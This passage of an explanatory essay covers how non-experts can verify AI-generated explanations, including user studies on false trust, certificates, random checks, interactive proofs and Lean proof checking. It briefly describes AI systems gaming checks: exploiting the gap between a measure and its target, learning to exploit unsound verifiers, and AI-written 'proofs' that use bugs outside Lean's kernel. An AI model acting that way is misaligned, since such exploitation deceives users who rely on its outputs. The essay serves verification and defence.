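# How a non-expert can check a machine-generated explanation: proof checkers, cross-examination and blind tests

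## What it means to check an explanation you cannot judge

AI systems now write proofs, diagnoses and scientific theories for people with no training in the subject. Some of this output is wrong, and a person outside the field usually cannot tell which by reading it. They can still test it, using methods from computer science, the courtroom and elsewhere. These methods differ greatly in how much subject knowledge they require and in what a good result establishes.

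Someone with only school physics might spend several evenings discussing gravity with a chatbot. The chatbot turns their hunch into eleven smoothly written pages with equations, adds a short simulation, and calls the result an important discovery. By September 2025, enough people were in roughly this position that eggsyntax (2025) wrote them a guide, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, warning that many more people had been fooled than had made a real discovery.

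The reader can't dismiss the pages outright, though, because AI systems do produce real research. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cites a trial called First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one AI solution to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions.

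The *claim* is the conclusion someone puts forward, here that gravity behaves in some new way. The *explanation* is the reasons or steps meant to show why the claim is true, here the eleven pages. A *non-expert* is someone who cannot tell by reading whether the explanation is right, so a professional biologist is a non-expert about gravity. The *checker* is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects a claim or an explanation.

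### True, correctly argued, understood

"Is it right?" combines three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the explanation is a correct argument for it, and whether the reader understands the explanation. The answers can differ even in school arithmetic. Suppose someone says that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the 6 on top cancels the 6 underneath. The claim is true, and a calculator confirms that both fractions equal 0.25. But the explanation is wrong, because cancelling the 2s in 12/24 the same way also gives 1/4, and 12/24 is 1/2. A reader may still follow the cancelling easily.

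The calculator confirmed the claim but did not check the explanation. That is enough for someone who only needs the value of 16/64, but someone who reuses the method will probably get the next fraction wrong.

AI advice can also be "right for the wrong reason", as Fok and Weld (2023) put it in *In Search of Verifiability*, a review of research on people who make decisions with AI help. They point out that someone who notices the bad explanation may reject a correct answer, and that avoiding this mistake still requires solving the problem from scratch.

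A proof assistant, software that mechanically checks proofs written as code, can establish that an argument is correct even if nobody understands it. Tao warns that an important theorem may soon have a machine-checked proof that nobody can explain to anyone else. Something similar already happens on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and several of the people who submitted them have said that they are not qualified to verify them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also treats the correctness of AI proofs as the first question and their contribution to mathematical understanding as a further one.

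### When checking is easier than finding

A non-expert can sometimes check an explanation because confirming an answer can take much less work and knowledge than producing it. For example, finding a divisor of 8,633 to show that it is not prime takes 24 divisions if you try the primes in order. If the explanation states that 8,633 = 89 × 97, a reader who knows no number theory can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap is far larger for large numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1000-digit primes, where checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second but finding the pair is practically impossible.

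Factoring is easier to check than to do, but this isn't true of every task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists other tasks that are easier to check, such as sudoku, alongside some that are equally hard or harder to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether the diet does them good would take years.

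Checking an answer can be harder than producing one because the producer can pick an easy instance, while the checker has to handle whatever arrives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about tasks with many correct answers. As an extreme example, anyone can write a computer program that clearly stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Checking becomes easier if the checker can refuse obscure cases and ask for something plainer, as a non-expert using a chatbot usually can.

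*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems, using models both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Filtering answers through a judging model helped most with logic puzzles, sudoku and school mathematics. It helped less with questions of science, social science and general knowledge, which Lu and colleagues explain by arguing that verifying such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. If so, non-experts will struggle to check these answers because they lack that knowledge.

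Hard mathematics falls somewhere in between. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions step by step, and they consistently graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A grader that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so only the excess over that figure reflects checking. The graders were also strong mathematical models, so the result doesn't carry over to a person who cannot read the notation.

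Most of the gravity pages are hard for the reader to check. No single multiplication can verify them, and the reader lacks the physics needed to judge whether an equation applies.

### Why a convincing text is weak evidence

People who can't easily check an explanation judge it by how it reads. This is reasonable between humans, since a long, orderly and detailed account used to take effort and some command of the subject. A language model can produce an account that looks the same very easily, whether or not the content is right. Tao argues that generative AI optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output and so is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is supposed to measure. Human authors also tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. Polish can remove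 this information by making routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who cannot check them. They showed high school graduates eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another 25 also saw a written argument for each one.

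When people saw only the answer, they accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. When they also saw the written case, they accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade regardless of correctness, but their figures support a little weaker claim. Acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each percentage rests on about a hundred judgments, so the rise from 54% to 58% is about four judgments and could easily be chance. Still, people who had read a fluent argument for a wrong answer accepted it more often than not.

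Participants who said they could not solve the problem are closest to the non-expert defined above. Given the written case, they judged 51% of answers correctly, about the same as guessing. Yet participants as a whole rated these explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind in the study. A text with arguments both for and against the answer worked better. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 47%, while people still accepted 68% of the right ones.

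*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and performance. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose over these three stages. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have scored far higher by copying its answers.

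### Explanations that hand over something to check

Explanations can still be useful. Fok and Weld argue that they help a person decide only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI system answers only that there is a way through, the person cannot quickly tell whether that is true. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the system found the route by a different method from the one it describes, or describes no method.

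Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. Checking a drawn route can show that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, because a route that runs through a wall rules out only that route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one drawn route hardly helps. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

Fok and Weld supported the argument by tabulating 29 experimental comparisons from earlier papers, asking in each whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In five they clearly did, and those were exactly the five where, on Fok and Weld's reading, the explanation allowed verification. In three more the pair also did better, but showing the person the AI's answer and its confidence had worked without any explanation. The other 21 showed no such benefit. The match between verifiable explanations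 and better results is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already published. The 21 comparisons without a benefit are still hard to dismiss. Most of their explanations listed the features that had influenced the AI's answer, which gives a person very little to test the answer against.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check evidence when they have it. The study gave 208 non-experts eight public claims each, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. Each claim came with an AI verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. With one click, participants could open two documents the AI had relied on in the same window. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

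Participants most often named the evidence as the basis for their decisions, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. But adding a written explanation made them less likely to read all the evidence. Of those who got only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who also got a text defending the verdict and 55% of those who also got a text describing the AI's uncertainty.

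Reading less did no measurable harm here. People relied on wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 39% and 32% of the time with the two kinds of text, but these differences were not statistically significant. Conditions were favorable, though, because the documents were in ordinary English and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. The reader of the gravity pages would find that the evidence was more physics, which they could not judge either.

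### What a pass is worth

Every check makes mistakes, and for a non-expert the harmful one is *false acceptance*, when a checker passes a wrong explanation. The damage depends on how many wrong explanations the checker receives, and people routinely misjudge this.

Suppose 100 people each bring a claimed breakthrough, and 5 of the claims are true. (The numbers are made up, but a low share of true claims is realistic: eggsyntax notes that most new scientific ideas turn out to be false.) A check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. On average the outcome is this:

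| | True claims | False claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 4.75 | 9.5 | 14.25 |
| Check rejects | 0.25 | 85.5 | 85.75 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Of the 14.25 claims that pass, 4.75 are true, or one in three, so a claim that passes is probably false even though the check sounds about 90% reliable. Passing still raises the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 33%. A rejection is far more decisive, since only about 0.3% of rejected claims are true.

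In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are true, *t* the share of true claims that pass and *f* the share of false claims that pass, then the chance that a passed claim is true is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Raising *t* from 95% to 100% increases this chance only from 33% to 34%, while cutting *f* from 10% to 1% instead increases it to 83%. Adding a second check as good as the first would help nearly as much as that cut if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both checkers learned from the same source. If half the incoming claims were true, the chance would already be 90% with the original check.

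These figures don't hold if a chatbot can rewrite its explanation after every rejection. If each new version of a false claim has an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten tries give the claim a 65% chance of passing at least once. About 62 false claims then pass, along with nearly all of the five true ones, so the chance that a passed claim is true drops to roughly 7%. A reader who keeps asking for revisions until no objection remains is much closer to this case than to the one in the table.

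## Checks that carry a guarantee without subject knowledge

For some claims, a checker who knows nothing about the subject can reduce the chance of accepting a false one to one in a million, or to zero, and can prove that the chance is that low even if the system making the claim is trying to deceive. At one in a million, a chatbot that gets ten tries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a false claim through.

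### Answers that come with a certificate

A *certificate* is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm a claim without repeating the work. For example, the factors 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys computer programs that output a certificate with every answer.

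Their first example can be restated as a seating problem. A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarreled share a table. If a program answers that this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan, and the host checks each quarrel against it. If the program answers that it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of quarrels among an odd number of people, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carl, and Carl with Ann. The guests have to alternate between tables around the ring, so with an odd number the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, even though those two have quarreled.

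Both answers have a certificate here. The same is true of the maze, where an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit proves that there is no way through.

The host has to see why an odd ring rules out a seating plan, but does not need to know how the program found the ring or why every impossible case contains one, which is a harder theorem. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checking procedure is not enough if the user cannot see why passing it proves the answer. Someone who can't follow that argument has to take it on trust, but it is much less to trust than the whole program.

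A certificate can also consist of numbers. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) uses the claim that the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 2. The certificate is the pair −11 and 13, which satisfy −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides the left side, so it divides 2 and cannot be larger than 2. Since 2 divides both, the claim is true.

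A bug led Mehlhorn to certificates. He and Stefan Näher had written a software library called LEDA, which included a test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing without crossings of a network that had failed the test. Users had trusted the program partly because its method was known to be correct, but the code contained an error, which Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find. To support a "no", the corrected version identifies one of two small patterns in the network that cannot be drawn without crossings.

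A certificate protects the user in the same way against bad code, a bad method or a language model that guessed. Mehlhorn points out, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that the supplier can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. A failed certificate is less informative than a valid one, because the answer may be right and only the certificate wrong. Many problems have no known certificate. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred programs that produce certificates, and they call finding new ones an art.

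### A random test for a matrix product

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) describes checkers for programs that output only an answer. A checker can run the program again on other inputs, and it catches a wrong answer with high probability even if nobody has shown that the program works in general.

In 1979, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs only the answer. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. For example, let A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8), where the semicolon separates the rows. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product is (19 22; 43 50). Suppose an AI system gives C = (19 22; 43 51), where only the bottom right entry is wrong.

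The checker picks a vector of random zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and the result by A, and compares this with C times the same vector. If C is the right product, the two results always agree. Here there are four possible vectors:

| Vector | B × vector | A × that result | C × vector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
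| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

A random vector catches this error half the time, and it catches any wrong answer, whatever its size, at least half the time. To see why, take a wrong entry and pair up the vectors that differ only in the position for that entry's column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch cannot be zero for both vectors in a pair, and at least one of them catches the error. Twenty independent random vectors therefore all miss with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

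The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, while each random vector takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications for the full product, three million for one vector and sixty million for twenty. Faster ways to multiply exist, but the test still takes fewer steps because it uses randomness. Chen (2026) proved in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* that checking a product without random choices takes essentially as long as computing it. Given OpenAI's value for the fastest possible multiplication, such a check needs at least about n^2.25 steps, compared with n² for Freivalds' test. Generative AI developed the core of Chen's proof.

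Drawing the vector's entries from a larger range makes a missed error even less likely. *Explicit $H_3$ relation in the diagrammatic Hecke category* (2026), a paper in abstract algebra, uses this to give "anyone with any computer" a way to test its result. The chance that one run of the accompanying program misses an error is at most about one in four billion. Someone who has never heard of a Hecke category can run it, but will confirm only that certain matrices are equal. The reader still has to follow or trust a separate argument that these equalities prove the theorem.

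The supplier must not know the vector before settling on an answer. A system that knew the vector would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. For the same reason, the reader gets no guarantee from a chatbot that picks the "random" vector itself or reports that it has run the test.

### Questions that a bluffer cannot answer

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a color-blind checker holds two balls that look the same to them, and a friend claims the balls are different colors. The checker hides the balls behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped.

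If the colors differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the friend sees the same thing whether or not the checker swapped them, so even a skilled bluffer is right only half the time. The checker flips a fresh coin in each round, so a bluffer passes two rounds with probability 1/4 and twenty rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, again about one in a million. The guarantee fails if the friend can see the swap, for example in a mirror behind the checker.

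After twenty correct answers, the checker has good reason to believe that the friend can tell the balls apart. The checker still doesn't know which ball is red, or even that color is the difference, since the friend could be using a scratch on one ball. The test supports the claim that the balls differ, but it doesn't check the friend's explanation of how they differ.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea in the 1980s for graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A chain of four points is not isomorphic to a star, in which one point connects to the other three, even though both have four points and three lines. A prover can show that two large graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. To show that they are not, the prover would have to rule out every possible renaming,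 and for 20 points there are more than two quintillion.

Suppose a system claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that they differ in more than the names of their points. The checker secretly picks one graph by a coin flip, shuffles the names of its points and asks the system which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough system can always tell. If it is false, the copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the system can only guess. The checker needs no graph theory beyond how to shuffle names. Blum and Kannan's checker for graph programs works in much the same way, by feeding the program shuffled copies and seeing whether its answers match the hidden choice.

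Exchanges of this kind are called *interactive proofs*. The side that makes the claim is the prover and the checker is the verifier. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it, either always or almost always.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than a small stated probability.

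In the earlier formula, completeness concerns *t*, the share of true claims that pass, and soundness limits *f*, the share of false claims that pass. The 10% in the earlier table was an average over the false claims that happened to arrive, but soundness limits the chance that any single false claim passes, even one an adversary designed to get through.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The questions must be precise and mathematical, and the prover may need more computing power than anyone has, so Paradise's summary that the result covers "any problem you could dream of solving" is too generous.

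The theory also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, but people do. If the color-blind checker misremembers the swap in 5% of rounds, an honest friend gets through twenty rounds without an apparent mistake only 36% of the time. If the checker forgives up to three mistakes, the honest friend passes 98% of the time, but a bluffer now passes about once in 780 attempts. More rounds would fix this, provided the checker's mistakes are random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses this problem for people who question a language model. Earlier work had assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds.

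*Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a second language model used as the verifier may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of the model's competence. More rounds do not help much then, because a model that misses a flaw in the first round will probably miss it in the twentieth. Repeated questions to the same model are not independent, unlike the fresh coin flips behind the one-in-a-million figure.

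### Spot-checking a long proof

A wrong proof of a million lines may contain a single bad line, and a checker who reads twenty random lines will almost certainly miss it. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the *PCP theorem* (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof"). It shows that a mechanical procedure can rewrite any fully formal proof in a longer form for which a few random spot checks are enough.

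The rewriting spreads every error over almost the whole text. For example, the message 3, 5 can be continued as a straight line: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, which differs from the first line everywhere except at the start. A longer message needs a curve instead of a line. Two different curves through 100 numbers each can agree in at most 99 places, so if the encoding lists 10,000 values, checking one at random distinguishes them at least 99% of the time.

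The checker has no correct proof to compare with, so the construction also turns the rules of proof into equations between such curves. If one line of the original proof does not follow from the others, the equations fail at most of the points. The checker also spot-checks whether the listed values lie on a curve, because a dishonest prover could write down any values. A correct proof always passes, while any text written for a false claim fails each round at least half the time. The checker reads the same number of places in each round, no matter how long the proof is.

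One step toward this theorem was to question two provers who cannot communicate, like suspects in separate rooms. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how this lets a verifier check very long computations. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work grows only as a power of the number of digits in the computation's step count.

The prover has to fix the whole rewritten proof before learning where the checker will look. Cryptography can enforce this. Blockchains such as Ethereum use short proofs of this general kind. Many of these systems prevent cheating only by provers with realistic computing power, because one who could break the cryptography could also cheat.

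For ordinary mathematics, spot checks may not be worth the trouble, because a proof assistant can check all of a formal proof. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argues that the proof assistant Lean has made the PCP theorem unnecessary for checking proofs. That seems right when the proof is short enough for a computer to read in full. Spot checks are more useful when someone else has run a computation that the checker lacks the resources to repeat.

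### Models trained to prove their own answers

A model that gets 90% on an algebra test may still be wrong about the one question a student asks it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to prove to a sound verifier that each answer is correct, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the model's average accuracy.

Amit and colleagues tried this with a very small model (6.3 million parameters) that computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The certificate was a pair of numbers like −11 and 13 above, and the verifier could never accept a wrong answer. They trained one version on examples of valid proofs. They trained a second version further by letting it produce its own proofs and reinforcing the ones the verifier accepted. A third version learned from examples that also showed intermediate steps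 of the calculation.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model gave correct answers much more often than it could prove them. With examples of proofs alone, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of those were correct. So a pass guaranteed that an answer was correct, but a rejection was almost no evidence that it was wrong. This is the reverse of the earlier breakthrough example.

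Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the reinforcement method. But such training usually lacks the guarantee, because its verifiers "have rarely been provably sound", as Paradise, a co-author, acknowledged in 2026. A model trained against an unsound verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's gaps. Each verifier also still needs its own trained prover, and Paradise lists a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as an open problem.

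Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and check its output with separate software. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to propose certificates for control systems, such as an energy-like quantity that always falls, which shows that the system will settle down. The software checks each proposal and returns any counterexample, and the model tries again. Retrying is safe because the software never accepts a wrong certificate, however many attempts the model makes. The software also locks the specification, so the model cannot change it to make the task easier.

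*ModelEquivBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to optimization problems that language models have written as mathematics. Its checker recalculates everything in exact arithmetic, ignoring the model's text and the solver's report of success. If a check fails, the system reports the matter as undecided.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of these methods need a claim in exact mathematical form. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that the classical results on interactive proofs assume a fully defined computation and do not carry over when the answer depends on human judgment or on a source such as the web. Other researchers have proved that no general method can fill this gap. If the result depends on many judgments all being right, the verifier has to check each of them.

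Chen and colleagues found a method that works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments were wrong. The verifier can then check a sample whose size depends on that share, not on the total number of judgments. The method needs only one AI system, unlike debate, in which two argue opposite sides. They argue that the condition is natural, since people make mistakes anyway, and that asking several people the same question can help to meet it. But the condition fits their example of a legal contract badly, because one bad clause can ruin a contract. Even if three people judge each clause, two wrong answers about that clause are enough to change the verdict.

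A certificate can also be valid but prove less than the user wants to know. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies, for example, that the weighted coverage of a set of claims is exactly 82.3%, given what a language model extracted from the documents. It does not try to certify that a diagnosis is correct, which would require a mathematical description of the world.

The reader of the gravity pages could use these methods on parts of the text. If the simulation multiplies large matrices, the reader can check the products with Freivalds' test. If the chatbot claims to have solved an equation, the reader can substitute the solution into the equation and see whether both sides agree. Neither check tests whether the equation describes gravity or whether the prose is right. A correct matrix product passes even if the chatbot's account of how it found the numbers is nonsense.

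## How a proof checker works and how it can fail

Freivalds' test checks only an answer, but a proof assistant checks every step of a theorem's proof. The reader doesn't have to follow any of them, and the method works for almost any claim that mathematicians can state exactly.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions that any new proof can build on.

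People used to write formal proofs by hand. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As a result, people now receive formal proofs that nobody has read.

### A theorem in two lines

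Take the claim that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number. In Lean, the claim and its proof can look like this:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that for every whole number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2 × k. The second line is the proof. It shows that a suitable k exists by giving one, n itself, and then showing that n + n = 2 × n. Lean's library already contains a proof that 2 × n = n + n, under the name `Nat.two_mul`, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

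Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement. If the second line named n + 1 instead of n, it would need a proof that n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The library theorem proves a different statement, so the check would fail without the kernel having to work out that the new equation is false.

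Every chain of proofs ends in definitions and *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has at least one. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object. None is controversial in ordinary mathematics.

Anyone can add another axiom in a single line, and it can even be the theorem they are supposed to prove. Whoever wrote the gravity pages could declare as an axiom that gravity behaves in the new way, and Lean would accept everything that follows from it. Authors can also write `sorry` where a step is missing. Lean then gives a warning, carries on and records the gap as an extra axiom.

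These gaps and additions are easy to find. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind the theorems it cites. If the list contains anything except the three standard axioms, a step is missing, someone has added an assumption, or the proof relies on a calculation outside the kernel.

### Why the source of the proof doesn't matter

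Unlike the two-line example, most proofs don't spell out the whole proof object. Lean's home page has a short proof that every number above 1 has a prime factor, and it leaves most of the steps to a command called `grind`, which searches for an argument. `grind` is complicated and may well contain bugs. The part of Lean that turns typed text into proof objects may well contain bugs too. It is much bigger than the kernel, as the Lean developer Mario Carneiro points out in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024).

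Users don't have to trust either of them, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. If `grind` makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so the user loses some time but doesn't end up with a false theorem.

An AI model can also guess or retry any number of times, as it can when producing a certificate, and a kernel without bugs will still not accept a proof of a false statement. The user only has to trust the kernel, a small program that is the same for every theorem.

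This argument covers only the kernel's result, not what a user sees on the screen. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is missing a step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the check marks beside a nonsensical proof made possible by a bug outside the kernel, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

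The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group, and recommends stronger checks for them:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Missing steps and honest mistakes in this theorem |
| List of axioms | Missing steps and added assumptions in anything the theorem relies on |
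| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that a program inserted without a kernel check |
| Comparison with a trusted copy of the statement | Code that changed what the statement means |

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Some people thought the code proved those papers right, while others thought it showed very little. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard disagreed with both in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) and proposed four questions to ask before believing such a claim. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet answered all four, although Buzzard had no reason to expect a failure.

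| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the original claim? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
| Does the code compile? | A computer, sometimes a very large one |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A comparison program and a trusted copy of the statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several separately written kernels |

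Only checking that the statement matches the claim requires an expert. That can be a lot of work, because the statement may rest on thousands of lines of new definitions. A non-expert who can follow installation instructions could use a computer to answer the other questions.

When Lean compiles the code, it processes every file and builds every proof. Lean files can contain ordinary programs that run during this step, and in principle one could delete the user's files. Buzzard therefore compiles AI-generated code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can do no damage.

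Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its author claims. For example, a file can change Lean's notation so that a familiar line means something new. The tool *comparator* deals with this. Someone the user trusts writes a short file, called the challenge, that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which can't run code. Outside the sandbox, it passes the data through the kernel and checks that the theorem is exactly the one in the challenge. The user also gives it a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory.

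The kernel itself may still wrongly accept a false proof. The usual protection is to run the exported data through other kernels, ideally written by different programmers in different programming languages. A proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel will probably fail in another.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

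People announce proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and nearly all are wrong. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) notes that this time there was no paper for experts to read. Alpöge had posted a four-page note and the Lean code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) went through Buzzard's four questions in turn and certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

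Specialists in Lean and number theory had already done the work that required experts, which was to vet Mathlib's short statement of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the check matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition.

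Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To check whether it proved the right statement, the community wrote a challenge file that stated the theorem and imported only Mathlib. Two separately written tools, comparator and a mode of a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in the challenge file.

As for kernel bugs, Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did several kernels written by other programmers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is free of contradictions.

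Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the check from the published files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules (separate files) compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the main theorems rely on and found no errors.

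Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to find. I would worry about this if the model had determined whether the proof was valid, but the kernels did that. Rubinstein also published the scripts, and other people got the same result without using them.

Some of the runs stopped without a verdict, but they had found no error, so they weren't evidence against the proof. One kernel, lean4lean, stopped on five modules because they exceeded its default limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because the proof used a kind of definition they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof.

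A reader who has never heard of the zeta function can therefore be about as sure as a number theorist that the hypothesis is true. But the kernels' check doesn't show either of them why it is true, and mathematicians are still working that out.

### A false proof that passed two kernels

Lean's kernel had a good record before 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody ever reported a *soundness bug*, one that lets a kernel accept a false theorem, in the previous version, Lean 3. Coq, a related, older system now called Rocq, occasionally had such bugs.

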